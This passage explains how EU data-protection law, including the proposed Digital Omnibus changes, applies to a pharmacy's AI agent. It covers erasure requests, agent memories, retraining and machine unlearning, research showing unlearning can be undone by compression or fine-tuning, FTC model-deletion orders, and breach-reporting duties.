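In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that the package contains two separate proposals. The one amending the AI Act is already in force, but the one that would amend the GDPR isn't law yet.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on the GDPR proposal on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The governments rejected this, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and added rules on pseudonymization instead. They also support an exception that would let companies use sensitive data to develop and run AI systems. *New EU data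 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), in The Brussels Times, reports that they added safeguards to this exception. It could matter more to the pharmacy than anything else in the package, because it might make explicit consent unnecessary.

The main dispute is about a new article on legitimate interests. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including data people typed into chats or social media decades ago. The governments' text refers to the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway and covers only specific cases. White describes the same provisions more neutrally, as clarifying the legal ground while still requiring safeguards. If noyb is right, the third step of the EDPB's test would no longer constrain AI companies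 much.

Europe's data protection authorities also see no need for the special article on AI training, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides that summarises their joint opinion of February 2026. If lawmakers keep the article, the authorities want a clearer right to object and more transparency. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations with the governments can start only after that. Until a new law takes effect, companies have to follow the existing GDPR.

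### Following an erasure request

Suppose Dana asks the pharmacy to erase everything it has learned from her. The GDPR gives her this right in certain situations, such as when the pharmacy no longer needs the data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, or it used the data unlawfully. The pharmacy normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It can refuse to delete records that another law requires it to keep, such as invoices, but that doesn't entitle it to keep copies in an agent's memory.

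| Where the data went | How the pharmacy can find it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Through Dana's account | Delete it, apart from legally required records |
| Dana's own memories | Through her account | Delete the entries, their search vectors and cached copies |
| Shared memories | Through a record of each entry's source, or by searching for her details | Delete them or rewrite them without her details |
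| Summaries and skills | Through a record of the sessions that contributed | Write them again from the other sessions |
| Training sets | Through her account if the link still exists, otherwise by searching the text | Delete her chats from every version |
| Weights | No separate record exists | Retrain the model or try to suppress the data |

Stored memories are the simplest case, both legally and technically. Loomba and Leong compare them to a conventional database, in which people can have rights to see, correct and delete their data. The GDPR also requires the data to be accurate. If the pharmacy's agent wrongly recorded that Dana has epilepsy when she was ordering for her son, she could have the entry corrected, and the pharmacy should also correct any summary that repeats the mistake.

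Deciding what to erase from a skill takes more judgement. The rule to mark a parcel urgent when a customer has less than three days' supply isn't information about Dana, even if the agent learned it from her. The pharmacy can keep the rule and delete the worked example that contains her address. Deleting everything her session influenced would be safer for her, but it could remove a lot of useful knowledge that contains nothing personal.

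To check that a deletion worked, Lin and colleagues recommend measuring whether the agent still uses the record, inspecting what the agent derived from it, and testing again after old data is restored or the agent writes new memories. The repeat test matters because restoring a backup could bring Dana's record back, and an agent could copy her diagnosis from an old summary into a new memory. The pharmacy therefore needs a list of deletions to repeat after every restoration. The list should identify the deleted records without including their contents.

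Finding the training copies is harder if the pharmacy has removed the account details, as OpenAI does. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra data just to identify someone. But if Dana supplies information that lets the pharmacy find her chats, such as the wording of her message, the pharmacy has to act on her request. It also has to tell anyone it gave the data to, such as an outside training firm, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

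### Retraining without the data

The most reliable way to remove Dana's influence from the weights is to retrain the model without her chats. If her data entered only during fine-tuning, the pharmacy can go back to the model it started with and repeat only the fine-tuning, using the remaining chats. It could do this once a month to handle all the erasure requests it has received. A company that updates its model every few hours would have to go back to the last version from before Dana's first chat and redo every update since.

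*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to retrain only the affected part of a model. The company divides its customers into groups, trains a separate model on each group's data, and combines the models' answers. If Dana's chats are all in one of 20 groups, the company retrains that group's model and leaves the other 19 alone. It can save more work by adding each group's data in ten slices and keeping a copy of the model after each one. If Dana's chats are in the eighth slice, the company repeats only the last three, or 1.5% of the total training.

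The saving shrinks when many people make requests. If k people ask for deletion and each is equally likely to be in any of S groups, the expected share of groups affected is:

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 groups, one request affects 5% of them, ten requests affect about 40%, and fifty affect about 92%. More groups would lower these shares, but each model would learn from fewer customers and might give worse answers. The company also has to keep each person's data together, because a request from someone whose chats were spread over all 20 groups could force it to retrain every model.

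Even perfect retraining can reveal the removed data to somebody who still has the old model. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that the old and new models gave to possible next words, and used the differences to guide an extraction attack. In some cases this doubled the attack's success. If the pharmacy had published its old weights, or shared them with other pharmacies in federated training, its new model could help an attacker find what the pharmacy had just erased.

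### Suppressing the data instead

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. One common approach trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget while still doing well on everything else. The training software looks for weights that minimise:

error on other people's data − λ × error on Dana's data

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the forgetting. The model loses useful abilities if λ is too high and can still reproduce Dana's text if it is too low. Developers' usual practice of changing the weights as little as possible is a weakness.

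*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model is compressed after unlearning by storing its weights less precisely. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.37 to 0.36, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4, so the compression undoes the change. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. The tests used books and news articles, so the figures may differ for personal details. Companies routinely compress models to save money, so they could restore erased knowledge by accident.

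An attacker who can train the model further may also recover erased information. Deeb and Roger (2024) used erasure methods on facts that models had learned, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the others, even though the retrained facts shouldn't have helped anyone guess them. The methods had apparently hidden the facts instead of removing them. An ordinary customer of the pharmacy couldn't do this because it requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

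The EDPB mentions unlearning among the extra safeguards that may help a company pass the balancing test, but doesn't treat it as proof that a model has become anonymous. A pharmacy that suppressed Dana's data could reasonably tell her that its agent was now much less likely to repeat it, but not that the data was gone. Training with strong differential privacy from the start would reduce the problem.

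### Orders to delete a model in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete whole models, without trying to separate out each person's influence. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. It also alleged that the company had used millions of face images from users' photos to develop its face recognition technology. Everalbum agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data of users who hadn't consented, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

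The Everalbum settlement rested on the principle that a company shouldn't profit from data it obtained by deceiving people, whether or not anyone could extract a photo from the models. Everalbum would have had to delete even an anonymous model, which could survive under the EDPB's third scenario. Requiring deletion in such cases is a stronger deterrent and avoids the technical argument about weights. But an individual user has no right to demand it, and deleting a large model because of a small share of its data would also harm everyone who relies on it. European regulators have to weigh such harm before they order a deletion.

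### Duties while the agent is running

Most of the GDPR's requirements apply before anyone asks for erasure. A company must carry out an impact assessment in advance when its use of data is likely to endanger people's rights, and large-scale use of health data always requires one. The pharmacy should list each place the agent sends data, who can read it, and what could go wrong. The EDPB also expects records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. An assessment made before launch would go out of date if the pharmacy later turned private memories into shared skills.

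Data collected for one purpose can't automatically be used for another. Dana gave her address to help the courier find her, so the pharmacy has to consider separately whether it may use her message to train an agent. It should state specifically that training is a purpose, since a vague phrase about new services was not enough in the Iruda case. The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. That limit applies to each copy, so deleting chats after 90 days achieves little if the pharmacy keeps the same data in old training sets and agent memories for years.

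If a shared skill shows Dana's address to another customer, this is a data breach, even though nobody broke in. The pharmacy has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to Dana is high, the pharmacy also has to tell her, which requires knowing that the address is hers. If finding the people affected would take disproportionate effort, for example because the pharmacy has removed the account details, it has to make a public announcement instead. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists simpler breach reporting and impact assessments among the planned changes.
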